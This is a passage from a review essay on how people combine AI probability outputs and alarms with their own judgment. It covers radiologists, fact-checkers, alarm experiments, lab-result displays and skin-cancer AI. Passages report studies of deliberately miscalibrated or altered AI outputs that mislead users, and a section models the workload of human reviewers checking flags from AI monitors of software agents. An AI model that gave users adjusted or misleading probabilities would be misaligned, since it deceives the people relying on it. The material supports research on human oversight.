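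Even the trained participants would have had trouble with a low threshold. When participants estimated a 5% chance of a blast before seeing the AI, the true chance was around 30%, by a rough calculation from the group averages. After training, it was about 17%. With a decision threshold of 10%, their estimate would still have been below the threshold when the true chance was above it.

### Are adjusted numbers worth the loss of accuracy?

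These studies recommend different adjustments. Vodrahalli and colleagues made the AI sound more certain so that people would follow it, while the blood-cell experiment found that people learned better from a less certain AI. Nizri and colleagues used an average survey value for γ, and their adjustment would mislead anyone who already reads probabilities correctly. A designer who alters the number has to know who will see it and what they will use it for.

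An altered probability also leads to the wrong answer when the operator combines it with private information. If the true risk were 8%, Nizri and colleagues' adjustment would show about 3%. An owner who then found the damp patch and doubled the odds would estimate the risk at 6% and wait, although the true risk had risen to 15%.

Some of the researchers themselves object to hidden adjustments. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users and write that they are not proposing the method for practical use. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* argues that a system's calibrated probability should remain available, and that any version altered for teaching should be openly labelled. That seems reasonable for a leak detector too, which could show cautious numbers in a practice mode and calibrated ones for real pipes.

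The flat trust ratings in Nizri and colleagues' study are weak evidence that trust would hold up over time, because participants saw only 20 cases, spread over many different probabilities. Someone who used such a system every day, like the loan manager who keeps records, would probably notice that the probabilities were wrong, since about four of every 20 cases shown as 94% would fail instead of about one.

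Li and colleagues' second experiment suggests how people might react to learning that a number had been adjusted. Participants who were told that the AI was overconfident rated their trust in its predictions about 15% lower than those who were not told, although its accuracy was the same. They were less likely to follow its wrong advice but more likely to reject its correct advice. However, this AI was simply overconfident, and people might react more mildly to an adjustment meant to help them, or more angrily to one that someone had hidden. None of these studies describes telling participants that a number had been altered for their benefit. Telling people about the adjustment could also cancel its benefit, since an owner who knows that a displayed 6% stands for 12% may convert it back.

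## Does showing the number stop people from following the machine uncritically?

In two large experiments with real AI predictions, people who saw the probabilities mostly gave them too little weight. Some also moved towards the AI in the wrong cases, which is a different mistake from trusting it too much. Designers often show a probability beside a system's advice because they worry that people would otherwise follow the advice without thinking. The number is meant to help people decide when to trust the system and when to trust themselves, since they have more reason to doubt advice with a stated chance of 55% than advice with one of 98%.

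### Following often and following well

Agreement with the leak detector is a poor measure of reliance when owners have information the detector lacks, because they may be agreeing with it in homes where it is wrong.

Suppose the detector recommends calling the plumber in 100 homes whose owners would otherwise wait. In 40 of these homes, the owner can see a damp patch that the detector can't sense, and 20% of those 40 homes have a leak. Only 5% of the other 60 do. The threshold is still 10%, so the owners should follow the detector where there is a patch and ignore it elsewhere.

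| What the owners do | Homes where they call | Expected cost | Lost by calling too often | Lost by calling in the wrong homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call only where there is a patch | 40 | 7,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Call where there is a patch, and in 30 other homes | 70 | 8,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Call in 40 homes chosen at random | 40 | 10,600 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Always call | 100 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

The owners who choose at random follow the detector exactly as often as they should, but they do worse than those who always follow it.

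The last two columns follow the method of Guo and colleagues, who measure reliance only in cases where the person and the system disagree, so researchers must record the person's own answer before showing the advice. The benchmark is a rational user, who pays 7,000 here. The baseline is the better of two crude policies, always following the system (10,000) and never following it (11,000). Owners can therefore save at most 3,000 over the baseline by combining their own judgment with the system's advice.

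Splitting the loss this way matters because the remedies differ. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge how often the AI is right may need to see its past accuracy. People who know its accuracy but still rely on it in the wrong cases may need better incentives, a clearer display or an interface that makes them stop and think.

### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) compared 227 professional radiologists with a rational user of the same information. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital. In a two-by-two design, they saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probability for each condition, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had not used the history, so radiologists who saw it had information the AI lacked.

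For each condition, they set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. No display included a recommendation or a threshold.

The AI, an academic model from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. Before they started, the radiologists saw figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its predictions.

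The clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts. The AI's probabilities did not significantly improve their estimates on average, although the radiologists did use them, and the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. They did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, but worse when its probability was in the middle of the scale. They also did worse with it in cases where, without it, they had been confident that a condition was absent. A rational user would not do worse because of an extra number.

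To find the cause, the researchers compared estimates that the same radiologist had made for the same patient with and without the AI. They fitted a model which, apart from a constant, can be written as

final odds = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b.

Both exponents are 1 for a rational user. For the radiologists, d was 0.87 and b was only 0.26. An AI prediction that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10 therefore multiplied them by about 1.8.

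The AI made some decisions worse because the radiologists treated its prediction as independent of their own judgment, even though the evidence overlapped because both were based on the same X-ray. They also gave the AI too little weight, but that can't explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who make only that mistake adjust their judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever they change a decision, a rational user would have changed it too.

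The loan specialists double-counted evidence in a similar way, which made them too sure of their own view. With the radiologists, the mistake could also move their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 5 homes in 100 have a leak, and an owner who has already found a large damp patch gets a detector reading of 12%. When such a patch comes from a leak, the detector usually reads far higher, so the reading should lower the owner's estimate. An owner who treats it as a separate warning raises the estimate instead, because 12% is more than 5%.

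According to the researchers' model, the radiologists faced this trap in about a fifth of their assessments, and in those cases seeing the AI's probability made their estimates worse. When that probability was between 20% and 60%, for example, they raised their estimates on average, while a rational user would have lowered them. They were more like the owners who call in 40 random homes than the ones who always call.

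The experiment says less about whether the radiologists acted at the right point. From their follow-up decisions, the researchers inferred that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a miss, which implies a threshold of about 33%. But they had no independent estimate of the costs to compare this with. (The slider labelled probabilities from 30% to 50% as "Unlikely", so a radiologist with this threshold would often recommend follow-up for a condition with that label.)

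As with the loan specialists, the errors the researchers found were in the estimates, so a printed threshold would not have corrected them directly.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. They calculate that radiologists should handle about half of the cases if a missed diagnosis is harmful enough, mostly without the AI's help. This advice holds only if radiologists keep making these mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would benefit from using both the radiologist and the AI.

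### Fact-checkers who worked less

Amateurs made a different mistake in a fact-checking experiment. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 Americans to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. The screen showed the statement, a calibrated probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. The probability came from GPT-4o, a leading language model when the experiment began in July 2024. Participants set a slider to their own estimate, and anything above 50% counted as "true". Each correct answer earned 35 cents, so wrongly answering "true" cost the same as wrongly answering "false".

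Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always copied the AI. But the researchers' estimates for three displayed probabilities show that participants did not always give the same answer as the AI.

| Displayed chance that the statement is true | Accuracy from always following the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
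| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure but worse when it was confident. They would have done better by following it whenever the probability was below 33% or above 69%.

Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was 100% confident than when it was 50% confident. They followed the AI too little when it was confident, so the drop in effort doesn't show blind obedience. It is also partly sensible, since a search will rarely change the best answer for a statement that is 98% likely to be true.

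In September 2024, about 2,000 new participants each judged statements under five arrangements. In two of these, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People know only that 65% of all statements are true | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People see one of three rounded values (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
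| AI decides confident cases, and people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, and people see only an average for the rest | 74.7% |

Showing the probability improved people's performance by more than 3 points, but they still did slightly worse than the AI would have done alone. The best arrangement did not give people the cases in which they neglected good advice. With that arrangement, showing them the number for the remaining cases made no significant difference.

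Seeing the AI's probability slightly reduced participants' effort. Those who saw it spent about 45 seconds on a statement, compared with 48 for those who did not, and looked things up for 63% of statements instead of 69%. The researchers estimate that this made participants' own judgement, before they took account of the AI, only 0.1 points less accurate overall, but 2.7 points less accurate when the AI gave a probability below 25%.

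Most of the lost accuracy came from overconfidence. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called certainly false were true, and 16% of those they called certainly true were false. The researchers estimate that accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if participants had judged their own evidence correctly, but by only 0.1 points if they had given the AI the correct weight.

Fitting the same kind of model to both experiments shows how far the two groups differed.

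| | Weight on the AI's evidence | Weight on their own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rational user | 1 | 1 |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The fact-checkers accepted the AI's output almost as given but gave far too much weight to evidence they found themselves. When that evidence should have multiplied the odds by 10, they multiplied them by about 40. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are open to advice but overrate themselves. This is only a hypothesis, because the tasks and AI systems also differed between the two groups. If it is right, a display that makes the AI look more trustworthy might help a radiologist but would do little for an amateur, who needs to see how often their own confident answers are wrong.

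People lose more accuracy by neglecting an AI's advice when the AI is better. The 2026 revision adds results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right about 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. If people responded to its probabilities as they had responded to GPT-4o's, they would be right 83.0% of the time. If they decided only the cases where the model was uncertain, accuracy would rise to 86.7%, barely above the model's accuracy alone. The 83.0% and 86.7% figures are predictions, and people who had used stronger models for two years might well defer to them more. The researchers also examined 20 of the new model's apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels.

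### Adding a number to a verdict

Both of these experiments compared showing a probability with showing no AI output. Designers whose systems already give a verdict need to know what adding a number does. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) tested this in two preregistered experiments, reported in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*. In the first, 445 online participants read facts about a person and made a prediction, such as whether a student would pass or fail a class. One group saw only the facts, another also saw the AI's prediction, and a third also saw the prediction with a graphic of how certain it was. Everyone learned the right answer after each of 40 cases.

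The verdict raised accuracy a lot. The graphic added a smaller gain that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it made participants' confidence match their accuracy more closely. In the second experiment, 600 people saw the uncertainty as a single value or a range, on a needle gauge or as a plot of dots. These formats did not differ significantly in their effect on accuracy.

The higher accuracy is weak evidence that the number made people more discerning. The AI had the same facts as the participants and was right in 76% to 88% of the cases, depending on the task, so most people could have gained simply by following it more often, without getting better at spotting its errors. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw the verdict alone did better than the AI they were using, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw the graphic. The difference is encouraging, but it rests on a handful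 of people.

The researchers could also be unusually sure of their numbers, because they checked their uncertainty estimates against the right answers before showing them to anyone. They write that their method would be "reckless and naive" without those answers. A bank or a school can't do the same check, because it has to show its numbers before it knows the outcome.

### Stating how accurate the system is

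A designer can also give one accuracy figure for the whole system, as Guo and colleagues suggest for people who misjudge it. Doing so made performance worse in a 2024 study by Melina Kunar, Giovanni Montana and Derrick Watson. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* summarises the study, in which more than 600 people without medical training looked for cancer in mammograms, most of them with a computer aid that marked suspicious areas. The aid was accurate in 33%, 66% or 83% of cases, and the researchers told only some participants the figure.

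Participants who knew the figure raised more false alarms, at least with the two less accurate aids, but the researchers found no effect on misses. If knowing the figure had only lowered people's threshold for acting, they should also have missed fewer cancers. Instead, they became worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, which is a loss no matter how serious each error is.

Kunar and her colleagues attribute this to over-reliance. That is plausible for the aid with 66% accuracy, because people may mistake that figure for its positive predictive value, which can be far lower.

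Over-reliance is a less obvious explanation for the false alarms with the aid that was wrong two times in three. People who know that an aid often fails may search the unmarked areas harder and mistake healthy tissue for cancer. In that case, trusting the aid too little would cause more false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate can't separate the two explanations, but comparing false alarms on marked and unmarked images would help.

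The figure was also the same for every image, so it didn't help participants judge any particular one. Someone who knows that an aid is right 66% of the time still has to guess which of its marks are wrong. Similarly, most of Li and colleagues' participants learned that their AI was overconfident, but knowing this hardly improved their accuracy.

### When a number makes people think, and when it lets them stop

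Three of these experiments recorded how long people took, which is a crude measure of how much they thought. The radiologists took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's probabilities. In Marusich and colleagues' first experiment, the display made no significant difference to the time taken. Compared with people who saw no AI prediction, the fact-checkers who saw the number spent about 7 seconds less on statements that the AI rated above 75% and 4 seconds less on those below 25%, but only 1 second less on those in between.

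So people seem to think about as hard as usual when they see a middling probability, while an extreme one gives them a reason to stop thinking. The only sign of extra thought is the 4% more time radiologists took, but they may have spent it reading another set of numbers, and it brought no improvement on average.

Looking things up less does little harm if people then accept a reliable answer. But in the fact-checking experiment, many participants stopped looking things up and kept trusting their own hunches, and overconfidence was worst among people who had not used an outside source. Showing such people the question "What have you found that the AI could not know?" might help more than adding detail to the probability.

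The fact-checking result may also depend on the threshold, which was 50%. The statements that looked most uncertain were also the closest to the threshold, so people put their effort roughly where it was most useful. With a threshold of 10%, the most uncertain readings are no longer the closest to it. A leak reading of 8% looks like a confident "no", so an owner who behaved like the fact-checkers would barely check the wall, even though 8% is so close to the threshold that a damp patch would change the decision. A reading of 55% looks uncertain, so the same owner would search carefully when they should just call the plumber.

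A line printed at the 10% decision threshold might redirect that effort by showing that a reading of 8% is much closer to the threshold than one of 55%. None of these experiments included such a line. A researcher could test this by giving owners something to inspect and recording how long they spend on it at each reading, with and without the line.

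## What happens when alarms sound many times a day?

Unlike the leak detector's owner, who gets one reading at a time and can stop to think about it, a nurse or plant operator may hear alarms all day while doing other work. If the event is rare, most of those alarms may be false, as in the example of the detector's 8% reading.

Suppose the detector has only a siren, and 1 home in 100 has a leak. The siren sounds in 90% of homes with a leak and 5% of dry ones. Among 10,000 homes, it sounds in 90 of the 100 that leak and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are true, so the siren's positive predictive value is about 15%. Although the siren rarely sounds in any one dry home, most alarms are false because there are 99 dry homes for every leaking one. The same siren would have a very different positive predictive value where leaks were much more or less common.

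| Homes with a leak | Chance of a leak after an alarm | Chance of a leak after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 10% |

Catching more leaks would barely raise the siren's predictive value. With 1 home in 100 leaking, it would be only 17% even if the siren caught every leak. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise the predictive value to 48%.

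An alarm with a 15% chance of being right is worth acting on if the decision threshold is 10%. Calling a plumber after all 585 alarms costs 58,500, while ignoring them all leads to 90,000 of damage from 90 leaks. So an owner who stops responding because the alarm is wrong 85% of the time is making a mistake. But if a visit cost 200, the threshold would be 20%, and the owners would together save 27,000 by ignoring every alarm. We therefore can't tell from a count of ignored alarms whether people are behaving badly unless we also know the predictive value and the threshold.

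### Turning error rates into a probability

A manufacturer may state how often a device detects real events and how often it raises false alarms, but leave the operator to work out what an alarm means. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022) tested whether radiologists can do this with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that looks for signs of disease in medical images.

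The researchers recruited 28 radiologists at conferences. The screen showed how common breast cancer was in a group of patients, the software's detection and false-alarm rates, and whether it had classified a patient's mammogram as positive or negative. Without seeing the mammogram, the radiologists used a slider to estimate the chance that the patient had cancer. In one case, 5 patients in 1,000 had cancer, and the software detected every cancer but also flagged 5% of healthy patients, so a positive result meant a 9% chance of cancer.

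On average, the radiologists' estimates were 30 percentage points too high, and those of 25 people without professional training were 37 points too high. The correct answers averaged about 5%, so the average estimates must have been around 35% and 42%, high enough to cross many decision thresholds. Both groups overestimated the risk even after a negative result from software that never missed a cancer, when the chance of cancer was zero.

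The common explanation for this mistake, that people forget the base rate, fits the radiologists, whose estimates did not vary significantly with how common cancer was. The lay participants did respond to the base rate, but their estimates were further off than the radiologists'. In *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases*, Branch and Hegdé (2023) gave lay people similar problems about cancer software, a breathalyser and a drone looking for snipers. No single factor explained more than about a quarter of the variation in their answers, so a reminder about the base rate would probably correct only part of the error.

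The lay participants in the earlier study also decided whether to recall each patient for further tests. They recalled 83% of patients after a positive result and 38% after a negative one. A high recall rate can be sensible, because a further test is often worthwhile at a low probability, and participants could weigh the harms as they liked. But no threshold can justify recalling patients whose chance of cancer was zero, and participants recalled many of them.

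The radiologists were volunteers with a few minutes to spare, and at work they would have had the image in front of them. They also made no recall decisions. Still, Branch and colleagues suggest a simple remedy, having the software show the probability of cancer for each mammogram. Users would no longer have to calculate the probability, but they would still have to compare it with a threshold. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) cites a study by Du, Huang and Yang on the effects of giving people different types of likelihood information. The study's title, *Not All Information Is Equal*, suggests that the type matters.

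### Responses to alarms and to silence

Operators can also learn an alarm's predictive value from experience. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, 2014) had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. While doing sums to order chemicals, the students decided whether to rework containers that an automatic check had marked with a red or green light. They gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one, so the decision threshold was 50%.

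The check caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how common faults were across groups, so that a red light was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Students practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw a summary of the system's right and wrong signals. During the task, they saw only the lights.

The best policy was to follow every red light in the 70% and 90% groups and none in the 10% and 30% groups. At 50%, following them made no difference. By the second half of the task, 16 of the 21 students in the 70% and 90% groups followed at least nine red lights in ten. Of the 35 students in the other three groups, 16 ignored nearly all of them, 3 followed nearly all of them and 16 did something in between.

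Students with a mixed strategy resembled people in earlier alarm research who follow alarms about as often as the alarms are right, which psychologists call probability matching. When nothing distinguishes the true alarms from the false ones, this leads to more errors than always making the response that is more likely to be right. In the 30% group, these students followed 47% of red lights. They would have been wrong about 49 times in 100, compared with 30 if they had ignored every red light.

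So after too many false alarms, students were often right to start ignoring the lights. This also left them time for the other task, and the groups with the less reliable alarms completed more orders. The cry wolf effect in the payment game described earlier was different, because the advice there already used the right threshold and players lost money by distrusting it.

Students in the 90% group also made a less obvious error when the light was green. Faults were so common in this group that a container with a green light still had a 59% chance of being faulty, so the students should have reworked those containers too. Only two did so nearly every time. In the other groups, students were right to accept a green light and almost always did. At least where the event is common, operators may need to be told how likely it is when no alarm sounds, as well as when one does.

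Manzey and colleagues then ran experiments in which students could check a container before deciding. Far fewer ignored alarms, even when checking took more effort, but a heavier workload affected this result.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) gave 80 students evidence of their own to inspect, which the students in the first experiment did not have. They looked at the lengths of bars in a picture and decided whether to reject a product. Half of the products were faulty, and the two errors were equally costly. An aid then showed either a red "Sort out" or a green "Pass". Both signals were right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the rest. The students learned the aid's accuracy through practice, and the display never showed it.

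The paper uses a statistical scale to report how well students told good products from faulty ones. The results below are rough conversions to accuracy.

| How students judged the products | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Alone | 81% |
| With the 90% aid, no feedback | 84% |
| With the 90% aid and feedback after each decision | 89% |
| With the 70% aid, with or without feedback | 79% |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students working alone, though they could have scored 90% by always following it. Feedback made them follow both its red and green signals more often. The weaker aid made students perform significantly worse, and feedback did not correct this.

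The weaker aid contained useful information, but students combined it badly with their own. If the aid's errors were independent of theirs, a student could have reached about 84% by requiring slightly less evidence to reject a product after a red signal and slightly more after a green one. In that case, Wiczorek and Meyer go too far in concluding that students should have ignored the aid.

Students' confidence in their own judgement did not predict how far they followed the aid, although the researchers had expected people to follow an aid when they trusted it more than themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they take some advice from a poor aid and still insist on contributing when the aid is better than they are. The experiment did not test this.

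### Alarms with several levels

A siren gives the same warning whether a leak is barely more likely than usual or almost certain. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an alarm that also indicated how likely the event was. Participants did a tracking task while deciding whether four numbers on a display came from a signal or from noise. The researchers found that such alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. The evidence was thin, however, because the experiment had only four participants, as Wiczorek and Manzey point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014).

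Wiczorek and Manzey tested the idea on 60 people in the simulated chemical plant. Both alarm systems raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. One showed the same red light for every alert and was right 43% of the time. The other showed red for 16 containers and amber for 52, with the message that the weight was "possibly too high". Its red alerts were right 88% of the time and its amber ones 29%. The screen gave colours and words but no percentages.

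When participants could not check the containers, those with single-level alarms acted on about 70% of them. Those with two levels acted on 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the amber ones, and made fewer wrong decisions. When participants could check, those with single-level alarms checked 92% of them. Those with two levels checked amber alerts just as often, but checked only 37% of the red alerts and acted on the other red ones without checking. Both groups then made about equally few errors, but those with two levels had more time for ordering chemicals. The researchers measured responses to alerts but not to green lights, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people act when no alarm sounds.

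In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared one, two and three levels of alert to see whether finer levels would help further. The 44 students who took part could not check the containers, and were told the true predictive values after practice. Both kinds of wrong decision again carried the same penalty, so the threshold was 50%. The last two columns below are calculated from the predictive values and the students' response rates, and count only errors after an alert.

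| Alerts shown, and how often they were right | Alerts acted on | Wrong decisions | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (43%) | 38 of 68 | 35 | 29 |
| Red (88%), yellow (29%) | 16 of 16, 12 of 52 | 22 | 17 |
| Red (88%), amber (50%), yellow (18%) | 16 of 16, 12 of 18, 1 of 34 | 18 | 17 |

Students made significantly fewer errors with three alert levels than with two, although in principle the third level should not have helped. An amber alert was right exactly half of the time, so acting on it and ignoring it were equally good, and a perfect player would have made 17 errors with either two levels or three. Students wasted effort on 12 yellow alerts with two levels, when yellow meant a 29% chance of being right, but on only one with three levels, when it meant 18%. Separating out the amber alerts seems to have made the yellow ones easier to dismiss.

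Alternatively, Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that students may have reduced the three levels to two by treating yellow like green. If so, a single alarm that sounded only for the red and amber cases might work as well. It would sound 34 times and be right about 68% of the time, and someone who obeyed it would also make 17 errors after these 68 cases. This binary signal would have its cut-off close to the decision threshold, like the 50% signal that helped the loan specialists.

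The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, and the number of missed faults did not fall significantly. That would be a poor result where misses are very harmful. Suppose a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, as in the leak example. The threshold would be 10%, so even a yellow alert that was right 18% of the time would deserve a response. If the students with three levels behaved as before, their errors would do as much harm as about 88 false alarms, compared with 39 if they acted on every alert. They might well have behaved differently with those payoffs, but a yellow light labelled "potentially too high" does not show that the threshold has changed.

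An alert level can therefore replace a printed threshold only if one of its boundaries is close to the operator's own threshold. Printing "18%" on the yellow alert would let an operator with a 10% threshold see that the alert is above that threshold. None of these experiments showed the percentage or the threshold on the alert.

### When there are too many alarms to answer

Even an operator who wants to respond to every alarm may run out of time. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) studied 10 nurses and 20 nursing assistants in a simulated hospital unit. Participants looked after three mannequins, one connected to a monitor, and also had to phone the pharmacy, enter blood results and give pain medicine. Each alarm stayed on for up to 75 seconds.

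Half of the participants had the monitor's default settings, which produced 18 alarms. For the other half, the researchers adjusted the monitor to the patient's condition, which left 11. None of the seven alarms they removed needed action.

| | Default settings | Adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 18 | 11 |
| Alarms that needed action | 8 | 8 |
| Share of alarms addressed | 68.9% | 86.7% |
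| Share of those addressed wrongly | 9.5% | 2.6% |

Participants with fewer alarms also found the work less demanding. Across all participants, those who reported a heavier workload tended to address a smaller share of alarms (correlation −0.54). This doesn't prove that feeling overloaded made them miss alarms, because the settings changed both the workload and the kinds of alarm.

The averages don't establish that the higher response rate meant safer care. People with the default settings addressed about 12 alarms each, while the others addressed 9 or 10. The default group could have handled all eight alarms that needed action and skipped only useless ones, or they could have missed several that mattered. A response rate for those eight alarms would show which happened. The lower error rate is better evidence for the adjusted settings, since it counts mistakes in the alarms people did address.

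Removing alarms was safe in this experiment because the researchers knew which ones were useless. In a real ward, raising a cut-off usually removes some true alarms along with the false ones.

### People who review flags from AI monitors

None of these participants reviewed flags from a fraud detector, a content filter or a monitor for a software agent, so extending the results to people who do is an inference. The arithmetic of rare events still applies directly.

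Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 actions by software agents each day, and 10 of them are harmful. At the siren's error rates, it would raise about 509 flags, of which only 9, or under 2%, would be true. If a review costs 2 and catching a harmful action saves 1,000, the threshold for reviewing is 0.2%, so every flag is worth reviewing. But at two minutes per flag, the reviews would take one person about 17 hours a day.

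If a reviewer has time for only half of the flags and they all look alike, the half they review will contain about half of the flagged harmful actions. Showing a probability or an alert level with each flag would let the reviewer start with the actions most likely to be harmful. In the chemical plant with three alert levels, the red and amber alerts made up half of all alerts but contained about four fifths of the faults that the system flagged.

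Reviewers can usually open the case rather than rely on a coloured light alone, so the closest evidence comes from experiments in which people could check an alarm. Those results are encouraging, but in Wiczorek and Manzey's version, people checked by counting green marks in a picture, which always gave the right answer. A reviewer who opens a suspicious payment or an agent's log may spend much longer and still not know whether the flag was correct.

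## Do threshold displays change what clinicians and patients do?

In a clinic, a display can help people understand a risk without changing what they do, or change what they do without improving patients' health. The medical studies below each measured one or two of these three outcomes. None of them tested a probability with the decision threshold printed beside it, so the evidence comes from displays that share some features of that design.

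### A line on a test result

Patients in the United States can increasingly look up their own laboratory results online. The usual display gives only the standard range, so a patient can see that a result is slightly too high but not whether that is dangerous. Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, tested adding a line outside the standard range, labeled "Many doctors are not concerned until here". The line marks a test value rather than a probability but otherwise works much like a threshold display.

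The researchers asked 1,618 American adults to imagine reading three of their own test results: a platelet count, the liver enzyme ALT, and creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Everyone saw each result slightly outside the standard range and then far outside it. One randomly chosen group saw the results on a number line with the extra mark. The other groups saw the same line without the mark, a version with coloured blocks and labels such as "borderline high", or a version with a colour gradient. The table shows how many people said they would contact a doctor urgently or go to hospital about the slightly abnormal results.

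| Result, and where the extra line was | Standard range only | Labelled blocks | Colour gradient | Extra line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT of 80 (line at 160) | 56% | 58% | 48% | 35% |
| Creatinine of 2.2 (line at 3.0) | 57% | 54% | 52% | 35% |
| Platelets at 135 (line at 100) | 50% | 53% | 52% | 44% |

The line also made the slightly abnormal liver and kidney results, which needed no immediate action, seem less urgent. On a six-point scale, the average rating for the liver result was 3.08 with the line and 4.00 with the standard range alone. Ratings of the dangerous, extreme results, which lay beyond the line, did not differ significantly between displays.

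The line had much less effect for platelets, where the differences in intended action were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The researchers suggest that the line helps most when a test has a narrow standard range and a wide range of possible values. A platelet count becomes worrying when it is only slightly outside its standard range, so the range of abnormal but harmless results is small.

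The labelled blocks also divided the scale at visible points, but they hardly reduced the number of people planning to seek urgent care. A label like "borderline high" describes the result without indicating when a doctor would start to worry, as the extra line does. However, the line came with a sentence about what doctors think, and that sentence alone might have had the same effect. An experiment could test this by showing some people only the sentence.

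About a third of the participants who saw the line still planned to seek urgent care for the liver and kidney results, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues accept that doctors may disagree about where to put the line, and that its position should depend on the patient and on whether the result is for a first diagnosis or long-term monitoring. A fixed line could wrongly reassure someone whose kidneys have just begun to fail.

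The experiment measured understanding and intentions, not what patients do about a real result. This limitation is common. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results* (2024), a systematic review, counted 16 studies that used only hypothetical results, one that used only real ones and one that used both.

Asking patients what they like cannot replace such tests. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (2026), another review, found that patients often want a plain statement of whether a result is in the healthy range. But in the experiment with the extra line, people rated all four displays about equally, even though one led to far fewer plans to seek urgent care.

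### Matching the number to the question

A probability can also fail to help because it relates to a different question from the one the clinician faces. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared several forms of AI output for diagnosing skin lesions. Its 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were qualified dermatologists. For each image, they chose one of seven diagnoses (three malignant or pre-malignant, four benign), first without help and then with one form of AI output.

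Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when a display gave the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses. Accuracy did not improve when the display gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant, or when it showed similar images with known diagnoses. Participants also spent about 16 seconds per case with the similar images, compared with 5 seconds with the probabilities.

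The single probability did so little because a doctor who reads "84% malignant" still has to decide which malignant condition it is. Tschandl and colleagues think this number may be useful for a simple choice, such as whether to take a biopsy, which is where a threshold would apply. Their result is therefore not evidence against showing a probability of cancer next to a biopsy threshold.

The gain from the seven probabilities was also in understanding, and some of it might not affect treatment. A doctor who mistakes one harmless growth for another has made a diagnostic error but may still correctly leave it untreated.

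A smaller part of the study came closer to measuring what clinicians do. Dermatologists reconsidered suspicious lesions they had already managed in person, this time with the AI's seven probabilities and without knowing the patients had been theirs. They switched from cutting out the lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, and the researchers report no offsetting increase in changes for malignant ones. If these decisions had been real, some patients would have avoided unnecessary surgery. But only 11 dermatologists took part, and some may have changed their minds because they were judging an image instead of a patient.

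The researchers also tested misleading probabilities by altering the AI's output so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. The altered output lowered the typical participant's accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, whereas the genuine output had raised it by 9.5, and even experts were affected. People were more likely to change their answer when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than it gave theirs. Displaying a threshold beside the false probabilities would not have corrected them.

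### A risk figure in the operating theatre

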